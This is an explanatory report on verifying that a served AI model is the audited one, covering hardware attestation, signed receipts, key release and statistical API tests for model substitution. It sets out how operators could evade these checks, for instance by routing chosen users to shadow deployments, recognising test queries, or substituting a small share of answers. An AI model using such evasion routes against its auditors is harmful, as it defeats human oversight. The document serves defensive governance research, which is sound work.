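# How an operator could serve an unaudited AI model despite attestation, and which designs prevent it

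## What attestation proves about a served model

Most people use large AI models over the internet. The models run on machines that a company owns or rents, and users see only the answers. An auditor may have examined a model before release, but an audit covers one set of files at one time, and an ordinary answer doesn't show which files produced it. The operator, meaning whoever runs the machines and decides where requests go, could serve a different model, and few people would be able to tell.

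An attestation is a report, signed by a computer's hardware, that states which software the computer loaded. Cloud companies already offer attestation for privacy. A hospital, for example, can check that only the expected program will handle its records. Researchers in AI governance want to use attestation to show that people are using the model an auditor examined. Testing a service from outside can expose bad behaviour, but it cannot confirm that the served model is the expected version, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation could confirm this, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

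The technology was developed around privacy, so many of its known failures are privacy failures. These failures also matter for model substitution, because an operator who can read a prompt outside the attested program can usually answer it from there too, with any model.

### How a machine shows what it loaded

Attestation uses hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, called its hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a short identifier for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The audited model is the exact set of weights that an auditor examined, and *h* denotes its hash.

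The software being checked runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the operator is not supposed to read or alter. It is often a whole virtual machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

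That proof begins when the machine starts. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, gives the example of a computer whose read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it. The bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. A protected register accumulates the hashes. If the register holds *r* and the next component is *c*, the new value is H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Later programs can't restore an earlier value, so they can't erase the record of a component that has run. The final value is the measurement, the hash of loaded software that an attestation reports.

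Someone checking the measurement remotely also needs a reason to trust it. Each chip gets its own secret key during manufacture. That key is used to certify a second key, which signs attestations. The manufacturer publishes a root certificate and issues certificates that link both keys to it.

1. The client, the software on the user's side, sends a random number that it has never used before (a nonce).
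2. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce, its firmware versions and a public encryption key whose secret half exists only inside the TEE.
3. The client follows the certificates up to its own copy of the manufacturer's root and asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them.
4. It checks the signature and the nonce, which rules out an old report sent again.
5. It compares the measurement with the reference value, the published hash of the approved software, and rejects firmware with known flaws.
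6. If everything matches, it encrypts the request with the key from the report. If anything fails or is missing, a well-built client fails closed: it refuses to continue.

Whoever appraises the report is the verifier. That may be the client itself, an auditor or a separate service.

Attestation catches crude tampering. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent's safety filter inside a TEE and tested three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation report in 100 trials, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification failed every time. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about five.

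A matching measurement does not show what the software does, so someone must also read the source code and confirm that it produces the published hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe using reproducible builds for this check, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program.

### Extending the check to graphics chips

Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), outside the processor's protected memory, so attestation has to cover both the processor and the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces how this works on NVIDIA's H100. Software inside the processor's TEE requests a chain of five certificates from the GPU and its driver, replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one, and checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any have been revoked. It then fetches a report containing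 64 records of components such as firmware and configuration, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. None of the records identifies the model's weights, which are loaded onto the GPU later. A GPU report that passes these checks shows that the chip is genuine and in a protected mode, but identifying the model depends entirely on the software on the processor side.

The largest models do not fit on one H100, so they must run across several. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs. This is mainly a privacy gap, but someone who can tamper with traffic on a link may also be able to change what the GPUs compute. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, but the operator still keeps some control. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that on one eight-GPU Blackwell system, the host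 machine still launches the virtual machines, assigns the GPUs and runs the switch that connects them. The customer can verify the processor's report, the GPUs' protected mode and the visible health of the connections.

Cost is largely no longer an objection. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran a model on CPUs alone, which cost about 22 times as much as using a GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of 1 to 3% on well-configured Blackwell machines and 30 to 40% with unadapted standard software. They work for a confidential-computing company and assumed the hardware was secure.

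### The links between an audit and an answer

People want assurance that an answer came from the audited model. That claim is true only if eight separate statements are true, and a valid attestation proves some of them.

| Link | Statement | What a valid attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The audited weights have hash *h* | Nothing; the auditor has to publish *h* |
| Loading | The machine that the verifier checked loaded *h* | Proof, if the measured software hashes the weights |
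| Persistence | It still runs *h* | Nothing directly; the measured software must prevent changes |
| Delivery | This request reached that machine | Proof, if the client encrypts to a key in the report |
| Origin | This answer came from it | Partial proof, if the answer returns under that encryption |
| Genuineness | The report comes from real, intact hardware | Proof, while the signing keys remain secret |
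| Verification | The verifier was honest and did the work | Nothing |
| Exclusivity | No other deployment serves the people who matter | Nothing |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence only that the remote system started with approved software in a genuine TEE. That is not enough to show which model the system loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a generic loader, which fetches encrypted weights after it starts and can serve many models. Its measurement is therefore the same whichever model it loads. To establish which model was loaded, the measured program can check the weights. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE hashes the incoming model, compares the result with the hash in the published audit record and aborts if they differ. If a program checks the file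 before loading it, an operator could swap the file in between. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by hashing the file while reading it into protected memory, so that the model uses the same bytes that the program hashed.

It is harder to prove that the measured software is still running, because a report describes a past state. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. They add that a fresh report may contain old values. A nonce proves that the hardware signed the report recently, but the measurement inside may date from a start-up weeks earlier. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) also distinguishes certifying installed software from guaranteeing what a device computes afterwards. Designers reduce the risk of later changes by excluding from the measured image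 anything that could alter it, such as a remote shell or a package manager.

Whether a user's request reaches the attested program depends on where encryption ends. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service provider decrypts the request and forwards it to the TEE. The arrangement accepts the loss of privacy, but the provider can also forward the request to a different model. Encrypting the request all the way into the TEE prevents the provider from reading or redirecting it. The answer may still come from a different model, because an attested program can itself call a model elsewhere. Jin and colleagues' agent did this openly. Its safety filter and the code that made the calls ran in the TEE, while the answers came from GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The attestation report was meant to prove that the filter ran, and it does not prove which model answered.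 Some designs also issue a receipt, a signed record that ties one answer to its request, the model and the attested machine.

Gloria Z observes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. Verification can also happen where users can't see it. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, a machine obtains a verdict from a verifier and presents it to others, who rely on the verifier when they accept it. Gloria Z also notes that an operator could start a second virtual machine beside the attested one and run a different model in it. Isolation prevents each machine from inspecting the other, so even a flawless report from one contains no information about the other.

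### Why the hash of the weights is not enough

Even if every link held for *h*, users could still receive answers from a system the auditor never tested, because the weights are only part of it. The served system is everything that shapes an answer: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), filters, settings and serving software. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge in their TEE and 58.9% on a GPU. They attribute the gap to the numerical precision of the weights and the amount of text the model could take in at once. A check of *h* would catch reduced precision, which produces new files with a new hash, but it would miss a change to the text limit, which is a setting and doesn't affect *h*.

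Proposals differ in how much they record. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate that lists the level of precision and the version of the serving software along with the hash of the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing the weights once at start-up, then certifying that the model produced a given output from given inputs under a particular system prompt. Gloria Z's standard is the most demanding, requiring the launch measurement to cover every component that influences the model's behaviour, including feature flags and environment variables. She adds that if the scheme does not fix the order in which the weights are hashed, two models that behave differently could share a hash, even if the hash function has no flaw.

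Operators resist full attestation coverage because they treat system prompts as trade secrets. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer's private agent, including its prompt, enters the TEE after the measurement, and the attestation report does not cover it. Operators could publish only a hash of the prompt, which would keep the text private but still reveal any change. Outsiders would then need an auditor who had read the prompt to tell them whether it was acceptable.

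### Five routes of substitution

An operator has five known ways to serve something other than the audited system while still showing a valid attestation. Each one breaks specific links.

- Sending chosen users or queries elsewhere breaks delivery. If the other machine is a shadow deployment, a running model that the operator does not declare to auditors, it breaks exclusivity too.
- Changing the system after the check breaks persistence.
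- Using a path that the check does not cover breaks delivery and origin for everyone on that path. The path may run through a gateway, a server that receives requests and passes them to the machines that run models. An unmeasured component inside the TEE is a similar omission, and there the broken link is loading.
- Relying on a verifier who colludes, or who never looks, breaks verification.
- Forging the hardware's report breaks genuineness, and with it every link that rested on the report.

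### Three motives

Which of these routes deserves most attention depends on what the operator wants. The most common suspicion is that a provider charges for a large model but answers with a cheaper one to save money. The savings depend on swapping the model on many queries, which makes the fraud easier to detect. If an operator swaps a share *f* of all queries and a tester makes *n* random checks, each of which would recognise a swap, the chance of missing every swap is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a tenth of queries are swapped, fifty checks will all miss the fraud about 0.5% of the time. Customers have a reason to run these checks because the fraud costs them money.

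Random checks do very little to protect a user the operator has targeted, such as a journalist or a rival company. If the operator targets one user among a million who send equal numbers of queries, ten thousand random checks have about a 1% chance of including any of that user's traffic. Protecting that user requires either non-targetability, meaning the operator cannot pick out one user's requests for different treatment, or a client that checks every connection itself. The targeted user wants the check to work and will run honest software.

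An operator could serve a different model, perhaps one without safeguards, to insiders who know about it and want it, which raises a concern about secret access and power. Their client can skip verification, and every other user's attestation remains valid and true. The operator may also be far more capable than a company cutting corners. Gloria Z contrasts such a company with a state that has physical access to data centres and leverage over chip makers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models and finds none adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities. Checking connections cannot expose a secret service whose users willingly take part in it, so an auditor would have to account for the machines themselves and what each one is running.

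## A design that ties each answer to an audited model

*Attestable Audits*, a design by Schnabl and colleagues, covers most of the links between an audit and an answer in a single system. It is meant for parties who do not trust each other. The model's provider will not hand over the weights, and the auditor will not hand over the test questions, since a provider who had seen them could train the model to pass. Users have no reason to believe either party, and the machines belong to a cloud company. The design loads the model and the test into a TEE, where neither the provider nor the auditor can read the other's files, and later ties each answer to the test result.

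### Three signed records

M is the model, AC the audit code, AD the audit data and R the audit result. M_q is a quantized copy of M that stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. p is a user's prompt and x is the answer. An attestation, written A(inputs → outputs), is a statement signed by the hardware that a computation on those inputs produced those outputs.

Suppose the hash of M begins with 7c, the hash of M_q with e0 and the hash of the test with 2b. The quantized model gets 51% of the questions right, and the provider then serves M_q to the public. The system produces three records:

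| Record | In the example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A(M → M_q) | 7c… → e0… | Approved software made M_q from M |
| A(M_q, AC + AD → R) | e0…, 2b… → 51% | M_q got this score on this exact test |
| A(M_q, p → x, R) | e0…, prompt → answer, 51% | This answer came from the model with that score |

Each stage opens with a new TEE that attests to a fresh public key, and the participants encrypt whatever they send to that key.

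In the preparation stage, the provider sends the full model, M, to the TEE. The program there quantizes M to produce M_q, hashes both versions, publishes the first record and returns an encrypted M_q to the provider. Providers can skip this stage if the TEE has room for the full model.

For the audit, the provider sends M_q and the auditor sends AC and AD, which the auditor and a regulator agreed on beforehand. The test runs in a sandbox so that neither a malicious model nor malicious test code can interfere with the program taking the measurements. The test releases only one overall score. The TEE publishes this score and the second record to a transparency log, a public record where entries can be added but not silently changed or removed, and then shuts down. Each new run needs a new key, so the auditor has to encrypt the test again, and the provider cannot quietly repeat the audit until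 the score improves.

According to the text, the signature binds the score to the model and the test, but the published pseudocode for this stage signs only the hashes of the model and the test. An implementer would have to add the score, R, to the signed data. Otherwise, someone could present a false score with a genuine signature.

In the last step, the TEE that will answer users downloads the earlier records from the log and includes them in its opening attestation, so users can see which model and audit it is committed to before they send anything. The provider loads the weights, and the program hashes them and shuts down if the hash does not match. The user then encrypts a prompt to the TEE's key, and the TEE returns an encrypted answer together with the third record. Each session runs in a new virtual machine with empty memory. If the answer is harmful, the user can take the record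 to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

If an operator loads a cheaper model into this TEE, the machine therefore will not run. The user's client needs the hash of the test that the regulator approved as well as the hash of the model, because a provider could find a lenient auditor and publish a genuine record of an easy test. Someone also has to decide what score is good enough.

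Schnabl and colleagues also deliberately allow a provider to audit the compressed copy, M_q, and serve M, treating the audit as a valid approximation. The first record proves that M_q came from M, but not that the two behave alike. In their tests, the quantized model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases and the full model in 2.6%. However, an average over 500 prompts is weak evidence about rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, and users would be getting weights that no auditor had run. Serving exactly the version that the auditor tested would close this gap, and that is easier now that TEEs can hold full-precision models.

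### What it cost in 2025, and what has changed

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. Because memory was limited, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; XSum, a test of writing short summaries; and ToxicChat, a set of user messages that includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

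| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 processor cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

At 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, a 38-token summary, the median length in the test, takes about 20 seconds. The TEE slowed the model by only a tenth, but it roughly doubled the cost because it required a machine twice as large. The rest of the added cost came from running without a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the cost of the processor without a TEE. By the prices in the table, the complete system cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

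Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to about five times. Later results suggest it can be far lower. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model without quantizing it, using an Intel TEE and an NVIDIA H100. A full MMLU evaluation took just under eight minutes, including about 12 seconds for hashing and attestation.

Producing a single answer with proof of where it came from took 43 seconds, against 14.5 without the proof, mostly because hashing the 15 gigabytes of weights took 27 seconds. Over a session of 50 prompts, the extra work fell to 11% of the total time because the program hashed the weights only once. A practical service would hash the weights when it loads the model and then keep them in protected memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues also hash the earlier turns of the conversation and the tokenizer, which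 converts text into the numbers a model works on.

Their prototype needs a model that fits on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that the overhead on Blackwell chips stayed low for a much larger model, with 229 billion parameters spread over four or eight GPUs. Moving data from the processor to a GPU was around 15 times slower in confidential mode, but that matters mainly while the weights are loading. They did not measure how long attestation takes, and nobody in these studies ran the whole process from audit to signed answer on a machine of that size.

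The size limit is still rising. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72, which extends the protection to a whole rack of machines, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. If it works as described, an auditor could test a very large model at full precision on the same kind of machine that later serves it, and would have little excuse for auditing a compressed copy.

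### A common format for receipts

Only software written for Schnabl and colleagues' design can read its third record, the receipt. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a receipt format that any verifier could use. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not yet a standard.

The two designs sign answers differently. Schnabl and colleagues request a new hardware attestation for every answer. In Tsyrulnikov's format, the software in the TEE creates a signing key, and the hardware attests to that key, typically once at start-up. The software then signs each receipt itself. A receipt has 16 required fields, and a recipient can check some of them much better than others:

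| Field | How a recipient can check it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model | Compare it with the hash in the auditor's record |
| Hashes of the request and the answer | Hash one's own copies |
| Hash of the attestation report | Obtain the report and hash it |
| Measurements | Compare them with the report, then with reference values |
| Nonce (optional) | Compare it with the number sent |
| Model name, time, "production" label | No independent check; the software asserts them |

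There is no field for an audit result. The recipient has to take the model's hash and look up the audit separately.

A valid signature alone proves very little, because anyone can create a key and sign a well-formed receipt with it. To establish that the answer came from a TEE, the verifier must get the attestation report, run the usual checks on it and confirm that it contains the key that signed the receipt. The measurements in the receipt must match those in the report exactly. The verifier must also reject machines in debugging mode and rule out old receipts by checking a nonce or keeping a list of receipts it has already seen.

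The software that issues a receipt chooses which optional measurements to include, and on Intel's TEEs the measurements that identify the application are optional. A verifier who checks only the measurements present could therefore accept a receipt that correctly identifies the platform without identifying the program. To prevent this, Tsyrulnikov requires verifiers to decide in advance which measurements they need and to reject any receipt that lacks them.

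Even a receipt that passes all these checks depends on the measured software. The model hash identifies files on disk, so it would stay the same if a program loaded those files and then compressed the weights in memory. The request and answer hashes show which texts the program signed, but they do not prove that the model generated the answer from the request. Someone has to read the source code to establish that it did. And since the attestation usually dates from start-up, the receipt cannot prove when the answer was produced.

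The format also leaves out the GPU, which a verifier has to check separately from the processor's TEE. Tsyrulnikov's own software performs the complete check only on AWS Nitro, a platform without GPUs where Schnabl and colleagues managed fewer than two tokens a second. The software also issues receipts on an Intel machine with an H100, but the report those receipts refer to does not contain the signing key. Under the draft's rules, they count as signed logs, not as proof that a TEE produced the answer.

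Publishing receipts in a transparency log would give auditors a record of when each one arrived, but it would not reveal receipts that the operator never submitted. Tsyrulnikov suggests numbering receipts consecutively, or having clients require proof that their receipt is in the log. Publishing receipts could also expose a private request if it has only a few likely values, such as yes or no, because an outsider can hash each value and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but then only people who know that value can check the receipt.

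### Why encrypted weights do not prevent substitution

Some systems add attestation-gated key release. The encrypted weights sit in ordinary storage, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and sends the service an attestation containing the public key. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back, so no other machine can use the reply.

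Key release ensures that the audited weights run only on approved machines, but it doesn't ensure that users' answers come from those weights. An operator can serve openly available weights, or a model it trained itself, without requesting the key. Even an approved machine could run unaudited weights unless its generic loader also checks their hash.

The technique is meant to prevent theft of model weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that spends millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer who could otherwise copy the weights. The customer runs the machines in that example, and the scheme does not require the customer to use the licensed model for any particular request.

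Confidential AI also found a gap in what attestation covers. In its system, a machine's attestation describes the software present at launch, but containers, which are packaged programs, start later. Two different containers on one machine therefore had the same attestation, and either could have obtained a key meant for the other. The company fixed this by giving each container its own identity, based on its exact image and the arguments that start it. The danger in that case was a leaked key, but the same gap would also allow substitution, because an unapproved program could answer users under the machine's valid attestation.

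The protection also depends on who controls the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit its access policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights. They also note that a model is normally unencrypted until its owner prepares it for the TEE. When the owner and the operator are the same company, as is common, that company can alter the model and serve the altered copy without using the key service.

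Key release does restrict an outside host. A cloud company that never sees the unencrypted weights cannot remove a closed model's safeguards and serve the altered version. It would have to substitute a different model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. An auditor could use that log to see which machines had loaded the audited weights, but the log would not record machines that had loaded different ones.

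### Rejecting answers without receipts

If clients discard every answer that lacks a valid receipt for the audited model, the operator can't get them to accept answers from any other model. The operator can still run another model, but the approved software signs receipts only for weights it has hashed, so that model's answers arrive with the wrong hash or with no receipt.

Part of this design already exists in a commercial product. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a private AI service in which a program on the customer's side checks the remote machine before each session and refuses to connect if the measurements do not match a published policy. Every answer also comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check. Because Cohere sells the service for privacy, the measurements it lists cover the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the inference software,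 the rules for containers, and the GPU's firmware and driver. They do not include a hash of the weights, which the program would need in the policy to refuse a machine running the wrong model.

The software can issue a receipt only when the answer is finished, because the receipt contains a hash of the complete answer. Chat services usually display text as the model produces it, so a user may read and act on a false answer before the client can reject it. The client can hold the text back until the receipt arrives. It can also verify the TEE and the loaded model beforehand, accept text only through the encrypted connection to that TEE, and keep the receipt as evidence.

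Strict clients will sometimes reject valid answers. Every software update changes the measurement, so a client with an outdated list of reference values will reject answers from a correctly updated machine. If the client then offers a "continue anyway" button, an operator can cause a failure and serve an unaudited model to anyone who presses it.

The complete design, from the audit to the rejected answer, rests on these assumptions:

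- The hardware is honest, and nobody can forge its reports. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep out an attacker with physical access to the machine, while Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks altogether. Running the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers would let each party choose which one to trust, but every additional TEE is another place from which the weights could leak.
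- The measured software does what its source code suggests. It must run the same weights that it hashed, and it must sign only for answers that those weights produced.
- The client has the right reference values for the software, the model and the audit, checks them every time, and fails closed.
- People have no other way to be served, such as an undeclared machine for users whose clients do not ask for a receipt.

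## Substituting a share of the queries: tests of paid model services

Clients can check receipts only if the operator issues them. Without attestation, customers of a paid model service can judge which model they are using only from its answers, and some are getting a different model from the one they paid for. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed a check of the model's identity. One service sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These cases involve substitution but no privacy failure.

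### What an outside tester can learn

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) set out the problem in the form later researchers adopted. An auditor sends prompts to a service's API, the interface through which software makes requests, and receives text. Some services also report log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. The auditor usually has a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison.

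For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the null hypothesis (the assumption the auditor tries to disprove) is that the service is honest:

P_actual(*y* | *x*) = P_advertised(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* that users might send.

If the two distributions differ for some prompts, users are not getting the advertised model. Cai and colleagues mostly tested whether an auditor could detect a quantized copy with 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones.

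| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the two models' answers apart | 49 to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family, but is right about its size or precision less than 5% of the time |
| Compare a batch of answers with a batch from the trusted copy | Some success with 70-billion-parameter models; very little with smaller ones |
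| Run a benchmark | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8% |
| Turn off randomness and look for identical answers | Commercial services never matched the local copy exactly in 100 queries |
| Compare log probabilities | The most sensitive test, but hardware and software also shift the numbers, and four of 11 providers disclosed none in March 2025 |

The classifier fails specifically on close copies. Cai and colleagues note that the same method had earlier distinguished entirely different models with about 98% accuracy.

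An operator can defeat even a sensitive test in two ways. It can recognise test queries and use the advertised model only for those, which works especially well against public benchmarks and questions about identity. It can also answer most queries with the advertised model and a few with a substitute. In the batch comparison, replacing 20% of the answers with those of an 8-bit copy reduced the detection rate to about 5%, the rate at which the test flags an honest service by chance.

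Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a determined operator, and recommended TEEs. Researchers have since built much better tests against mixing but have made less progress on recognition.

### How many queries an audit needs

Suppose an operator answers each request with a substitute with probability ρ, independently of who asked and what they asked. By the formula given earlier for random checks, *n* queries all miss the substitute with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of meeting it at least once requires

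*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 1% the auditor needs 299 queries, and at ρ = 5% it needs 59. These numbers assume that the auditor can recognise any substituted answer on sight, which is rarely true. If only a share *q* of substituted answers are recognisable, Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that ln(1/δ) / (ρ*q*) queries are enough, where δ is the acceptable chance of a miss.

One test measured *q* for a small Qwen model whose 4-bit copy was presented as the 16-bit original. It asked the model for 16 random bits. Language models are poor at producing random numbers, and each has its own biases, so the bits help identify the model. The 4-bit copy stood out in 42% of its answers.

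| Share substituted (ρ) | Queries to meet one substitute | Queries to notice one if *q* = 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 714 |
| 5% | 59 | 143 |
| 10% | 29 | 72 |

The last column is still optimistic, because answers that were not substituted sometimes look odd too. If they almost never do, a single odd answer is good evidence, and the required number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ρ. If they often do, the auditor has to show that there are more odd answers than usual, and the required number grows in proportion to 1/ρ². In that case, halving the share of substituted answers means the auditor needs four times as many queries.

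### Allowing for honest differences

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient way to compare a service with a trusted copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from the copy, and ranks the service's answer among the 100 by how unlikely its words are under the copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across the prompts.

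Averaged over substitution shares from 0 to 100% of queries, this test caught 4-bit copies 39 to 64% of the time, but 8-bit copies only 5 to 13% of the time. When the operator had added a hidden system prompt that disabled safeguards, the test caught it 86 to 90% of the time. A hash of the weights would miss such a prompt.

When Zhu and colleagues ran the test on commercial services, it flagged a small Llama model in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. This does not show that either provider was cheating. Honest providers choose different temperatures (how randomly the model picks words), repetition penalties, system prompts and levels of precision, all of which change the text, and they seldom document these choices. Comparing a service with a single reference set-up therefore cannot distinguish an unusual setting from a different model.

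Mei, Tian and colleagues designed the test in *API-TAIL* (October 2026) around this problem. Their null hypothesis is composite, meaning that a service counts as honest if its answers fit the advertised model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They also required that the test flag each honest service in no more than 10% of audits. They applied this limit to each service because an average across services could hide one honest provider that constantly failed the test.

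The auditor needs the advertised model's weights but asks the service only for text. The test has four steps:

1. Score each answer. At every token, the auditor's copy of the model gives a surprisal, *s*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. It also gives the surprisal to expect on average, *H*, and the variance, σ². The answer's score is *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ².
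2. Adjust for settings. The auditor picks the one temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. Honest settings tend to shift the whole batch together, so this removes most of their effect.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare that count with a threshold. The auditor simulates honest audits under each legitimate configuration, finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed, and uses the highest of these counts.

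Suppose an answer's expected total surprisal under the model is 120, with a standard deviation of 10. An answer with a total of 155 scores 3.5, so the audit counts it. For long answers from the Qwen model in the study, an audit of 200 requests flags the service only if it counts at least six such answers.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and from services running possible substitutes. They treated 26 services as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check of their settings. The highest false-alarm rate among these was 6.9%. To measure detection, they constructed dishonest services by mixing real answers from a substitute with answers from the advertised model. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that caught the substitution for Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens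 and were generated with fixed settings, while long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's usual settings.

| Substitute | Short, ρ = 5% | Short, 10% | Short, 25% | Long, ρ = 5% | Long, 10% | Long, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 76% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 29% | 83% | 100% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
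| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative that uses only some of its weights for each token | 23% | 73% | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 11% | 42% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Gemma's substitutes were easier to catch. At ρ = 10%, the test detected them in 89 to 100% of audits. Longer audits increased the detection rate in most cases. With 400 requests, the rate for the previous Qwen release from the outside provider rose from 33 to 62% on short answers and from 69 to 93% on long ones.

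This is a large improvement on earlier tests. When Mei and colleagues adapted the batch comparison and Zhu and colleagues' ranking test to the same range of honest configurations, neither test caught any substitution at ρ = 10% on short answers. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone checking whether a service runs the audited model. On long answers, the previous release was almost undetectable when it came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. The outside provider was serving the same release, so the difference presumably lies in how each of them runs it. A developer that serves its own models has older releases and experimental versions available, and these are harder to detect than a rival's model.

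The test is also unlikely to detect very small shares. Mei and colleagues did not test ρ = 1%, but at that share an audit of 200 requests would contain two substituted answers on average. The test flags a service only when six or more answers stand out. Even if every substituted answer did, only about 2% of audits would reach that threshold, unless some honest answers stood out too.

Which providers the test flags depends on which configurations the auditor accepts as honest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties and similar settings out of the accepted configurations, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service on short answers rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. With those settings included, the test still flagged a provider that adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. But the accepted configurations also include 8-bit and 4-bit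 weights, so the test tolerates reduced precision by design. To confirm that a provider is serving the exact file they examined, an auditor would have to rely on the file's hash instead.

### Services with secret weights

Mei and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, which most auditors of closed models don't have. Those auditors can use tests that compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted source of the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin applied their random-number test to 17 commercial and open models, mixing answers from pairs of them to imitate a dishonest service. With 80 queries, they caught substitution in 11% of audits at ρ = 5%, 30% at 10% and 85% at 30%. The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures exclude a fifth of the pairs, many of them closely related models, because the test could not distinguish them well enough.

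In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used questions at the edge of what a model knows, because models differ in which facts they get wrong. With two rounds of questions, the test caught the operator 95% of the time once 15 to 34% of requests went to a budget model. When the operator replaced Anthropic's Sonnet with GLM-5, a model of a similar class, that share rose to 55%. An operator could therefore divert a substantial share of its traffic and still pass many of these audits.

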